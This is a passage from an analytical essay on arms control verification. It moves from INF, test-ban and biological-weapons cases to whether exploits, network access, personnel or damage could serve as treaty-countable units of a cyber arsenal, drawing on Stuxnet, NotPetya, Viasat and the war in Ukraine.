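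The claim that detection had changed nothing also became weaker after 1987. In 1988 the Reagan administration announced that it would conclude no strategic arms treaty until the Soviets dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle it, and their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the ABM Treaty. So American pressure did work, but six years after the discovery. That delay was tolerable for a half-built radar, but a response that slow would have been useless against a violation that brought a quick advantage.

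Hafemeister's larger complaint was that the executive branch never calculated the net military effect of Soviet violations and compliance. When the Senate approved START in 1992, it required the president to compare the military significance of the two. The March 1993 report devoted 11 pages to violations, a little over two to compliance and just over one to the comparison. It listed six violations of the INF Treaty, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed and a ten-day refusal to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister found none of the six militarily significant and contrasted them with the destruction of 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads.

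A probable seventh violation is harder to dismiss. The Soviets had passed 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them, and the United States learned of this only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. The Soviets had declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, so American monitoring had missed nearly a quarter of the total. The Soviets replied that they had made the transfers before the treaty took effect. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's own Pershing missiles. By 1990 the missiles threatened hardly anyone, but that was because the communist governments of eastern Europe were collapsing and had nothing to do with American monitoring.

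Hafemeister's comparison also answers a slightly different question from Nitze's. A treaty that destroys 1,846 missiles could leave the United States better off even if the Soviets had hidden enough others to matter. This is a good reason to keep the treaty, but it does not show that every violation was too small to be significant.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not similar missiles on ships or aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence believed that Russia had begun developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships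 or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either set of tests could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. (Russia denied this throughout, and said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres.)

American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, but the Obama administration did not raise it with Russia until 2013 or make its accusation public until 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016, about eight years after the first suspicions. The treaty's forum for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003 (Thielmann 2017, *Can the INF Treaty Survive?*).

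In March 2017, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a House committee that Russia had deployed the missile deliberately "to pose a threat to NATO", as PBS's *Russia has deployed banned missile, U.S. general says* (2017) reported. In July, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017), a senator asked whether he agreed that Russia got no military advantage from it. Selva replied that, given where the missile was, the Russians "do not gain any advantage in Europe", and that this was as close as he would come to agreeing. Both statements can be true because Russia could already threaten NATO bases with missiles on ships and aircraft. Another missile aimed at those bases was a threat, but it added little to what Russia could already do.

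James Mattis, the defence secretary, had also written in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By the standard of the 1970s, then, verification could have been adequate even if it had missed this breach. The United States did detect it, but the treaty still ended. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in October 2018, citing Russia's violation and China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of this kind. At a last meeting in January 2019, the Russians offered to put the missile on display. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy it, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

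It is hard to say how much the decision was due to the violation and how much to China. Selva had told the House hearing that American forces could meet all their current requirements while keeping the treaty, so military necessity alone does not explain the decision. At his Senate hearing, he gave a political reason for acting, which was that failing to enforce one treaty makes all the others "less compelling". The five-part test leaves this reason out because it covers what Russia could do with the missile. Many in Washington were asking why the United States should keep a promise that Russia had broken.

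Selva's answer also covered only the missile's location at the time. The 9M729 is mobile, and by late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of it. A violation that is insignificant when an official assesses it may be significant two years later, so an official who calls it insignificant is partly predicting how much it will grow.

### What follows detection

In March 2017 two House subcommittees held a hearing on the Russian missile, at which Wolfsthal (2017), a former Obama official, testified. The hearing's title, "After Deployment: What?", echoed that of Fred Iklé's 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Iklé had worked out the article's argument at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) argues that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears the consequences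 will outweigh its gains.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, sets out the responses to cheating that Iklé considered. Iklé thought world opinion would do little because the public forgets quickly. Economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain because the injured country might not want to put its other policies at risk. He therefore thought these responses would probably fail without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that existed before the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated.

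The deterrence condition shows why Iklé thought restoration was too weak. If the other side only takes away what the cheater gained, the loss L is zero. The cheater keeps the gain if undetected and breaks even if caught, so the average value of cheating is (1 − p)G, which is positive whenever the chance of detection is below 100 per cent. If punishment adds a loss half as large as the gain, the average value becomes negative once the chance of detection exceeds 67 per cent.

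This exposes a gap in Nitze's definition of effective verification. Denying the violator the benefit of the violation is restoration in Iklé's sense. It protects the injured country, which was Nitze's main concern, but on its own it gives a government little reason not to try cheating.

Punishing a violation also hurts the country that does the punishing. Iklé wrote that those who want to deter violations must show they are ready to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race. A democracy may not be willing to do either over a radar or a few dozen missiles. Roberts adds that the problem is worse in treaties with many members, because a violation usually threatens only some of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

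### Three inspections or seven

Kennedy's negotiators had already faced a dispute over adequate verification that no technical study could settle. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

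The sampling formula gives a rough sense of how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that 100 tremors a year remained unexplained, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. By the deterrence condition, three inspections would be enough if the Soviets expected to lose more than about six times as much if caught as they would gain if undetected. Seven would be enough if they expected to lose more than about 2.2 times as much. Better seismographs would have left fewer tremors unexplained, but they could not have measured how much Nikita Khrushchev feared exposure.

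The American demand for seven inspections and the Soviet offer of three were both partly political. Kennedy's advisers doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would spy, and he complained that he had talked his colleagues into offering three because he believed the Americans would settle for it. Neither side gave way, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 left underground testing legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

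In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that such disputes are normal because how much verification an agreement needs depends on beliefs about world politics that evidence rarely settles. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, writing in 1961, assumed that both superpowers wanted above all to avoid nuclear war. The two strategists could therefore accept monitoring that would deter or reveal significant violations, and they treated a suspected breach as a matter for further negotiation. Reagan's officials considered the same monitoring inadequate because they assumed that Soviet leaders were aggressive and were preparing to fight a nuclear war. Krass had reached a view similar to Gallagher's in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI study, where he called adequacy an essentially political or subjective concept.

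A dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, partly supports Gallagher. Explosions at the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk, produced stronger seismic waves than explosions of the same size in Nevada. Analysts had to correct for this, and overestimating the magnitude by 0.3 roughly doubles the estimated yield, enough to make a legal 100-kiloton test look like an illegal 200-kiloton one. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the government split evenly. The Pentagon's civilian leadership, the Joint Chiefs and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the Soviets had probably broken the limit, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not.

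Reagan sided with the accusers. Hafemeister believes politics had entered the process, because a finding of Soviet cheating eased the pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal to ban all tests. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) also concluded in *The politics of verification* that people had misused technical arguments for political ends in this dispute. But in 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk from close by, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. Politics had decided how officials read an uncertain number, and the better measurement left them much less room for interpretation. Gallagher's argument applies more strongly to the other parts of the standard, such as which balance to protect and how much risk to accept, because no instrument can measure those.

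### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. It is the closest precedent for agreements on cyber weapons and AI, because small amounts can matter, legitimate work looks much like forbidden work, and a government can start production quickly.

An accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 gave some idea of how small the amounts can be. Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues later established that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, though others have estimated more. A threshold in tons, like the one that generals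 and senators discussed for chemical weapons, would make little sense for biological weapons.

Equipment reveals little about a factory's purpose, because the same kinds of fermenters can make vaccines, pesticides or weapons. A government with such a factory also does not need to keep a stockpile. Soviet planners, for example, designed the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce some 300 tons of anthrax agent within a year of an order to start.

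The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the programme soon after signing the convention. Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. By common estimates the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, across dozens of sites, and it continued until 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed.

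Western governments suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk but had little idea of its scale. They learned more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts maintained that the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States that year and described the programme in detail. Russia agreed to a series of mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but the Russian military never opened its biological sites.

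The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against Harold Brown's double bind, the argument that cheating large enough to matter would be large enough to see. The programme was one of the largest arms control violations on record, but its size did not make it much more conspicuous. Fermenters, unlike missile silos, have civilian uses, so even a hundred secret ones could pass for a pharmaceutical industry. A defender of Brown could reply that the programme never changed the military balance, because the United States could still have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and that the case cannot show what inspectors would have found, because nobody had the right to inspect anything. Both points are fair, though the visits of 1991 suggest that inspectors might have found a great deal of equipment and still had to argue about what it was for.

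From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would have declared their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text. The Bush administration thought the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.

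The objection about detection had merit. Random visits to declared sites would have missed a secret plant, and such a plant can be small. In 1999 and 2000 a Pentagon agency built a small plant in Nevada with equipment from ordinary commercial suppliers and grew a harmless relative of anthrax there, partly to find out whether American intelligence would notice. Supporters of the protocol replied that it would at least make cheating riskier and give governments a regular way to raise suspicions. Their argument was about deterrence and trends, while the administration wanted something closer to assurance. The administration rejected the protocol without getting anything stronger, and the convention still had no inspections.

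### Why some technologies resist agreement

The Americans objected that inspectors under the protocol would learn too little about weapons and too much about other matters. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined whether this combination of problems explains where arms control succeeds. They studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and judged each on its distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, the parties need more monitoring. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the country that allows it, because inspectors may pick up military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty.

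| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Examples | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with various kinds of monitoring |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | Production of nuclear material | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easily | Widely | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits that states checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
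| With difficulty | Widely | Biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970, drones, cyber weapons | Almost nothing |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the one exception to "almost nothing". Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory, because governments could agree on it only by leaving verification out. The nuclear case suggests that difficulty in telling civilian from military uses does not by itself rule out a verified agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors inside it learn little about a country's tanks or its other industries, so many governments were willing to let the IAEA in.

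The best evidence in the study comes from comparing two sets of talks that the same governments held at the same time. In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons while they were finishing SALT II, so relations between them were the same in both sets of talks. They signed SALT II but could not agree on what counted as an anti-satellite weapon. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked to ban the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and had trouble proposing any way for the Soviets to check that the Shuttle was harmless.

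Other parts of the study are less persuasive. Only five technologies fall into the worst group, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments may never have much wanted to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also did the grading themselves, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Their theory concerns whether governments can agree on monitoring, not whether the monitoring would catch a significant violation in time.

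A technology can also become easier to verify over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and long-range missiles from similar-looking pads and often used the same boosters for both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. American analysts could then tell them apart in satellite images, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

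## Whether a cyber arsenal has a militarily significant size

Vaynman and Volpe found that governments have hardly ever managed to limit the group of technologies that includes cyber weapons. Two governments that wanted to try would first have to agree on what to count. The five-part test requires identifying the smallest violation that would change the balance, which is impossible without a unit of measurement. There are four plausible units: the exploits a state holds, the access it has already gained to its opponent's systems, the trained people and organisation behind its operations, and the damage those operations could do.

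An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so it leaves even a well-maintained system open to attack. Applying the test of military significance also requires specifying which military balance is to be protected. Most of what follows uses each side's ability to command and supply its forces during the first weeks of a war, because an attack on computers seems most likely to matter then.

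### Counting exploits

Exploits are the closest cyber equivalent of warheads, and estimates of how many a state holds are low enough to make a treaty limit seem plausible. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) reports that Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded in 2016 that the American government was keeping dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands.

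Suppose that a treaty allowed each side 50 exploits and one side secretly kept 60. Whether the extra ten mattered would depend on what they opened. If an attacker has n independent ways into a system, and each has a chance q of working on the day, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is one half, a single exploit gives the attacker a 50 per cent chance of success, and five give a 97 per cent chance. A sixth adds less than two percentage points. But the only exploit that opens a particular system could be worth more than the other 59 combined. Wiesner similarly argued that hidden missiles matter most when the permitted number is low. For exploits, the relevant number is how many the attacker has for each target, and a ceiling on the whole arsenal does not control that.

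The best data on how long exploits last come from before AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart 2017), analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a group of exploit developers it calls BUSBY. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the discovery of its flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile.

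At that rate a state with 50 exploits would lose about three a year. Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-days, doubted the figures and put the average life closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. If exploits became useless at a constant rate and lasted a year on average, the same state would lose about 32 of its 50 within a year. A state cheating on a treaty can build up a secret stock slowly with a few people if its exploits last seven years. If they last one year, it has to keep replacing them, which takes more staff and gives the other side more to notice.

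Ablon and Bogart's 5.7 per cent is also only the share of flaws that other people found and made public. It leaves out flaws that a rival government had found and kept secret, and the number of those would determine whether giving up an exploit disarmed one side or both.

Destroying exploits would not achieve much for long in any case. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit, and nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less. This is the cyber equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time, and it is about as short as the agency's estimate of one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds. But plutonium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, while nobody has an inventory of undiscovered flaws. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask how a state could count virtual weapons that their owner can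 keep regenerating.

Inspection would also be a problem because an exploit, unlike a missile, loses much of its value once the other side sees it and can fix the flaw. The other side can also copy the technique. Rogers (2010), in *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the U.S. Air War College, argues that monitoring a cyber treaty could therefore start an arms race, as each side learned from the other's tools.

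### Whether one exploit can be decisive

A ceiling on exploits would be even less useful if a single exploit could change the military balance. The usual example is Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. By most accounts the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted this. It used four zero-day flaws in Microsoft Windows to reach the equipment that controlled the plant's centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. It then changed their speed so that the breakdowns looked random. Smeets says in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, that some Iranian scientists lost their jobs because their superiors thought them incompetent.

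Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to a report by the Institute for Science and International Security that Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarised. Iran kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium throughout. The institute's earlier analysis, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, judged that Stuxnet had failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to set Iran back while staying hidden. Albright and Stricker's *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* reports that Iran had largely recovered by the end of that year.

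A better case for Stuxnet's importance depends on how many centrifuges Iran could still build. The institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of that type, the Iran Times reported. Iran had 9,000 in place and had lost about 1,000 more in routine operation, which left enough materials for between 2,000 and 5,000. Stuxnet used up 1,000 of those, or between a fifth and a half of the reserve. This was a real loss, but it only delayed Iran. An explosion at Natanz in 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zetter in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. That explosion probably did more harm than Stuxnet to Iran's ability to replace centrifuges.

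The four zero-days were also only part of what the attackers needed. According to Smeets, they built a copy of the plant's equipment for testing, using centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and brought in nuclear scientists to check it. A Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped them collect intelligence. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from the case that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because turning an exploit into a weapon is complicated. A weak state that had stolen the same four exploits probably could not have built Stuxnet.

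EternalBlue is better evidence that one exploit can do huge damage. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying, developed it to break into Windows computers through their file-sharing system. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, a program called WannaCry used it to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and demanded payment. British hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations.

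In June Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, together with a second leaked NSA exploit and stolen passwords. NotPetya entered Ukrainian networks through an update to popular tax software and destroyed the data it found. It then spread to companies elsewhere, including the shipping line Maersk, and caused billions of dollars in damage. But nobody has shown that NotPetya affected the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and WannaCry had no apparent military purpose.

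A ceiling on zero-days would not have covered EternalBlue by the time it did this damage, because Microsoft already knew about the flaw and had released a patch. Many computer owners had not installed it. Smeets calls such an exploit a patched N-day and thinks that military hackers often need N-days as much as zero-days. Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. The leak also gave North Korea, Russia and every criminal group with internet access the same exploit on the same day, so a count of arsenals would have recorded one more exploit for each of them.

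The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, came closer to affecting a battle. On 24 February 2022, an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, Russian military intelligence disrupted the company's KA-SAT internet service. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman 2022) describes two simultaneous attacks. One flooded the network so that many modems had trouble staying online. In the other, attackers broke into the part of the network that managed the modems and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections, and some were still offline two weeks later. By Viasat's account, the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device, so the best-known cyber attack of the war may not have needed a zero-day.

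The military effect of the Viasat attack is still in dispute. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described "a really huge loss in communications". He later said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its landlines had kept working. Commanders who defended Kyiv remembered being cut off from front-line soldiers and unable to fly drones, but they blamed Russian jamming. Bateman thinks the loss of Viasat plausibly made their problems worse, since soldiers under attack might not have known whether jamming or the Viasat outage had cut their communications. If he is right, the attack helped Russia somewhat for a few days or weeks during the battle for Kyiv, which Russia lost.

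### Access already gained

The Viasat attackers needed control of one management network, and it did not matter how they obtained it. Access of this kind is a more promising unit than exploits because a planner who knows the defender well can work out the threshold at which it becomes militarily significant. Suppose that an army can command its forces over any one of three separate networks. An intruder with access to two of them can cause trouble but cannot cut off command, while access to the third would change the military balance. If Zhora's later account is right, Russia disabled Ukraine's backup and left the main network running, which is below the threshold. An army that adds a fourth network raises the threshold to four. The significance of a ton of nerve agent likewise depended partly on whether the defender's troops had masks.

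The defender can also look for this kind of violation without anyone's permission, because the evidence is on its own computers. A unit of Russian military intelligence broke into a Ukrainian electricity company in early 2022, probably by the end of February, and tried to cut the power on 8 April. Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET, a Slovak security firm, detected and stopped the attack while it was under way. Zhora said the attackers had meant to cut off 1.5 million to 2 million people.

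A defender that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder is there to spy or to attack. Rogers compares an intruder's tools with the software that administrators use to manage computers remotely. With the right access, the same user can copy a file or make the machine fail. According to Smeets, British intelligence broke into the core of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in 2010 and 2011 to intercept calls. It could presumably have disrupted them from there. Since no treaty forbids spying, a government caught inside a foreign network can always claim that it was only gathering intelligence.

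A treaty could avoid arguments about intent by forbidding even a single intrusion into listed systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons or power stations. But governments would give up intelligence they value, and they would have to tell each other which systems they most wanted to protect.

### People and organisation

Smeets divides a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and argues that people are the most important part. They include programmers, linguists, lawyers who check each operation, analysts who know the target country and planners who choose the targets. The force also needs practice networks to train on and somewhere to test its tools. More than 40 states had announced military cyber commands by 2022, yet relatively few had conducted disruptive attacks. On this view, a government that secretly acquires ten more exploits gains little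 unless it has the people to use them.

The first months of the war in Ukraine support Smeets's argument. Microsoft counted 22 Ukrainian organisations that Russia attacked with data-destroying programs in the first week of the invasion. Russia attacked about three organisations a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. In the first few months it used eight to ten families of such programs, a large share of all those researchers had ever found. Bateman reads the decline in attacks as one of several signs that Russia had used up what it had prepared and could not replace it fast enough.

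The number of teams that an attacker needs for a steady campaign is

teams = operations per week × weeks to prepare each operation

Suppose each operation takes one team eight weeks, roughly the time the Russians seem to have spent inside the electricity company. One operation a week then requires 8 teams, three a week require 24, and 22 a week require 176. The real numbers may be much smaller, because data-destroying attacks are probably quicker to prepare than attacks on a power grid. But whatever the preparation time, Russia would have needed 22 times as many teams to keep up the pace of its first week as to carry out one attack a week. Bateman thinks militaries that want to keep up cyber attacks in a major war may need standing forces many times larger than they need in peacetime.

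For a long campaign, the number of people is a good measure of a cyber arsenal's size. A force that grew from 8 teams to 176 would have to recruit and train for years, and foreign intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing. This is close to Harold Brown's double bind, because a force large enough to matter would be difficult to hide.

The double bind does not work for an opening attack. The same 8 teams could prepare 22 operations in 22 weeks and then carry them all out on the same day, if nobody found the operations first. A limit on the number of people restricts how fast a state can prepare attacks, but not how many it can save up.

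People are also difficult to classify, because a team that breaks into its own country's networks to test them is practicing skills it could use to attack another country's. Borghard and Lonergan think outsiders can measure hackers' skill more easily than they can count weapons, but they doubt that governments could limit skill, partly because governments do not employ everyone who has it. Governments can also call on criminals and volunteers. If AI systems take over finding and using flaws, the number of people will be a poorer measure of what a force can do.

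### Cyber attacks and the fighting in Ukraine

The most careful test of whether cyber attacks affect battles uses data from an earlier stage of the conflict. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) collected 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 acts of violence connected with the war in eastern Ukraine up to February 2016. They kept only events that more than one source had reported. They counted each side's daily cyber attacks and acts of violence, and concentrated on the heaviest fighting, between May 2014 and February 2015.

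Their model predicts each count from the recent past of all four. For the Ukrainian army it amounts to this:

army violence today = a × past army violence + b × past rebel violence + c × past pro-Ukrainian cyber attacks + d × past pro-rebel cyber attacks + other events

The other events include elections, holidays and ceasefires. The value of d would be negative if pro-rebel hackers had made the army hold back, and positive if they had provoked it.

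Violence by one side was reliably followed by violence from the other. Over 30 days, the army's attacks accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and rebel attacks accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in the army's. Cyber attacks by either group of hackers accounted for at most 2 per cent. Kostyuk and Zhukov also tested eight links between cyber attacks and violence, to see whether past activity of one kind helped to predict the other. None was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The hackers did not seem to respond to each other either. A similar analysis of 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria's civil war gave much the same result.

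This is strong evidence about small attacks, which make up nearly all of the data. One group of volunteers, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 76 per cent of the attacks in Ukraine, and the most common type, at 27 per cent, was flooding a website or network with traffic. The first cyber attack known to have caused a power cut happened in Ukraine in December 2015, ten months after the main analysis ends. Kostyuk and Zhukov got the same result when they included the later months, but one serious attack among 1,841 could hardly have changed the average.

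The data also don't show what Russia could have done if it had tried harder. Some experts told Kostyuk and Zhukov that Moscow was getting useful intelligence from Ukrainian networks and might have lost it by attacking them. The two researchers compare cyber attacks with aircraft in the First World War, which armies used mainly for reconnaissance and only later learned to use to devastating effect.

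Russia had more reason to try in 2022, and much more capable hackers than the volunteers of 2014, but Bateman found that its cyber attacks did negligible damage after the opening weeks. Russian forces were at times firing hundreds of missiles and thousands of shells a week, and one data-destroying attack a week added little. The cyber attack on the grid in April 2022 cut off nobody's electricity, while President Volodymyr Zelensky said that November that recent physical attacks had left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power.

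Later counts fit this picture, although they are less reliable. *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, an article on Anticoruptie.md, cites the CyberPeace Institute's count of over 650 pro-Russian attacks by mid-2025, none of them decisive on the battlefield. *Russia-Ukraine*, by the security company CybelAngel, counts 2,824 attacks on Ukraine in 2024 and 2025 alone. The totals differ so much partly because there is no agreed definition of a single attack, which would also be a problem for a treaty that limited the number of attacks.

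This is strong evidence against the idea that a state gains a military advantage simply by attacking more often, but weaker evidence against the idea that one well-timed attack could be decisive. The Viasat attack would be a single entry in any of these data sets, yet it probably mattered more than most of the other entries combined.

### The damage an operation could do

Damage is closest to what governments fear, and a threshold for it is easy to invent. Suppose an invader needs three days to capture a port and the defender's reserves normally take two days to get there by train. If a cyber attack stops the trains for six hours, the reserves still arrive in time, but if it stops them for more than 24 hours, the invader takes the port first. The smallest significant violation is therefore an operation that can stop the railway for just over a day.

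The threshold can be far lower if other forces are ready to take advantage of the disruption. Bateman mentions Israel's 2007 air raid on a secret Syrian nuclear site, which a cyber operation helped by disrupting Syria's air defences. The disruption had to last only while the Israeli aircraft were in danger.

Nobody can reliably measure this kind of damage in advance. Seismologists can estimate the yield of a nuclear test from the size of the tremor, but the damage a stored program would do depends on the network it is used against. Even its owner may not know how much that would be. Dan Geer, a computer security expert whom Smeets quotes, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter in its target, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw. NotPetya, for example, did far more damage outside Ukraine than an attack on Ukraine required.

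Sometimes the victim's own decisions cause most of the damage. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the equipment that ran the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down because it could no longer bill its customers and feared that the malicious software would spread. An inspector who had examined that software beforehand would have had no reason to predict a fuel shortage.

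A treaty could still ban cyber attacks based on the damage they cause, for example by forbidding those that cut off a city's electricity. A violation would be obvious to everyone in the city, even if it took months to prove who was responsible. But detecting it would help only with punishment, because the attacker would already have benefited.

### Warning time when access is already in place

A treaty that forbids only attacks gives no warning time, because the attacker gains the advantage through the same act that violates the treaty. Under a treaty that forbids intrusions, the violation occurs when the attacker breaks in, which can leave time to respond before the attack. The Russians who broke into the Ukrainian electricity company needed weeks to prepare, and a defender who had found them in the first week would have had most of that time to remove them.

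Suppose that preparation takes eight weeks, that the defender has a 10 per cent chance each week of finding the intruder, and that it needs two weeks to decide what to do and do it. The defender then has to find the intruder within six weeks, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

so it will be too late slightly more than half the time. After eight weeks the intruder has a usable advantage and can keep it for as long as the access lasts. The attack itself may take minutes. In Viasat's case, the attackers had only to send commands to modems that were already waiting to receive them.

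An intruder may keep such access for years. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis. If the hackers were ready to do that within their first year, detection in the fifth year was about four years too late to meet the timing condition.

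The defender can still take the advantage away on its own by shutting the intruder out and repairing the system, something that was impossible with missiles. That meets Nitze's requirement to deny the violator the benefit, and the defender need not persuade allies, punish anyone or even know who the intruder was. A late discovery is therefore much better than none, so long as it comes before the attack. However, an intruder who notices the search may attack before losing access, and the defender cannot be sure that it has found every way in.

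Detecting preparations on the other side's territory is harder. American satellites could photograph Soviet silos from orbit. To see inside a foreign cyber force, an intelligence agency would usually have to break into its networks, and Borghard and Lonergan point out that the target might mistake the intrusion for preparation for an attack. Monitoring the treaty could cause the kind of crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

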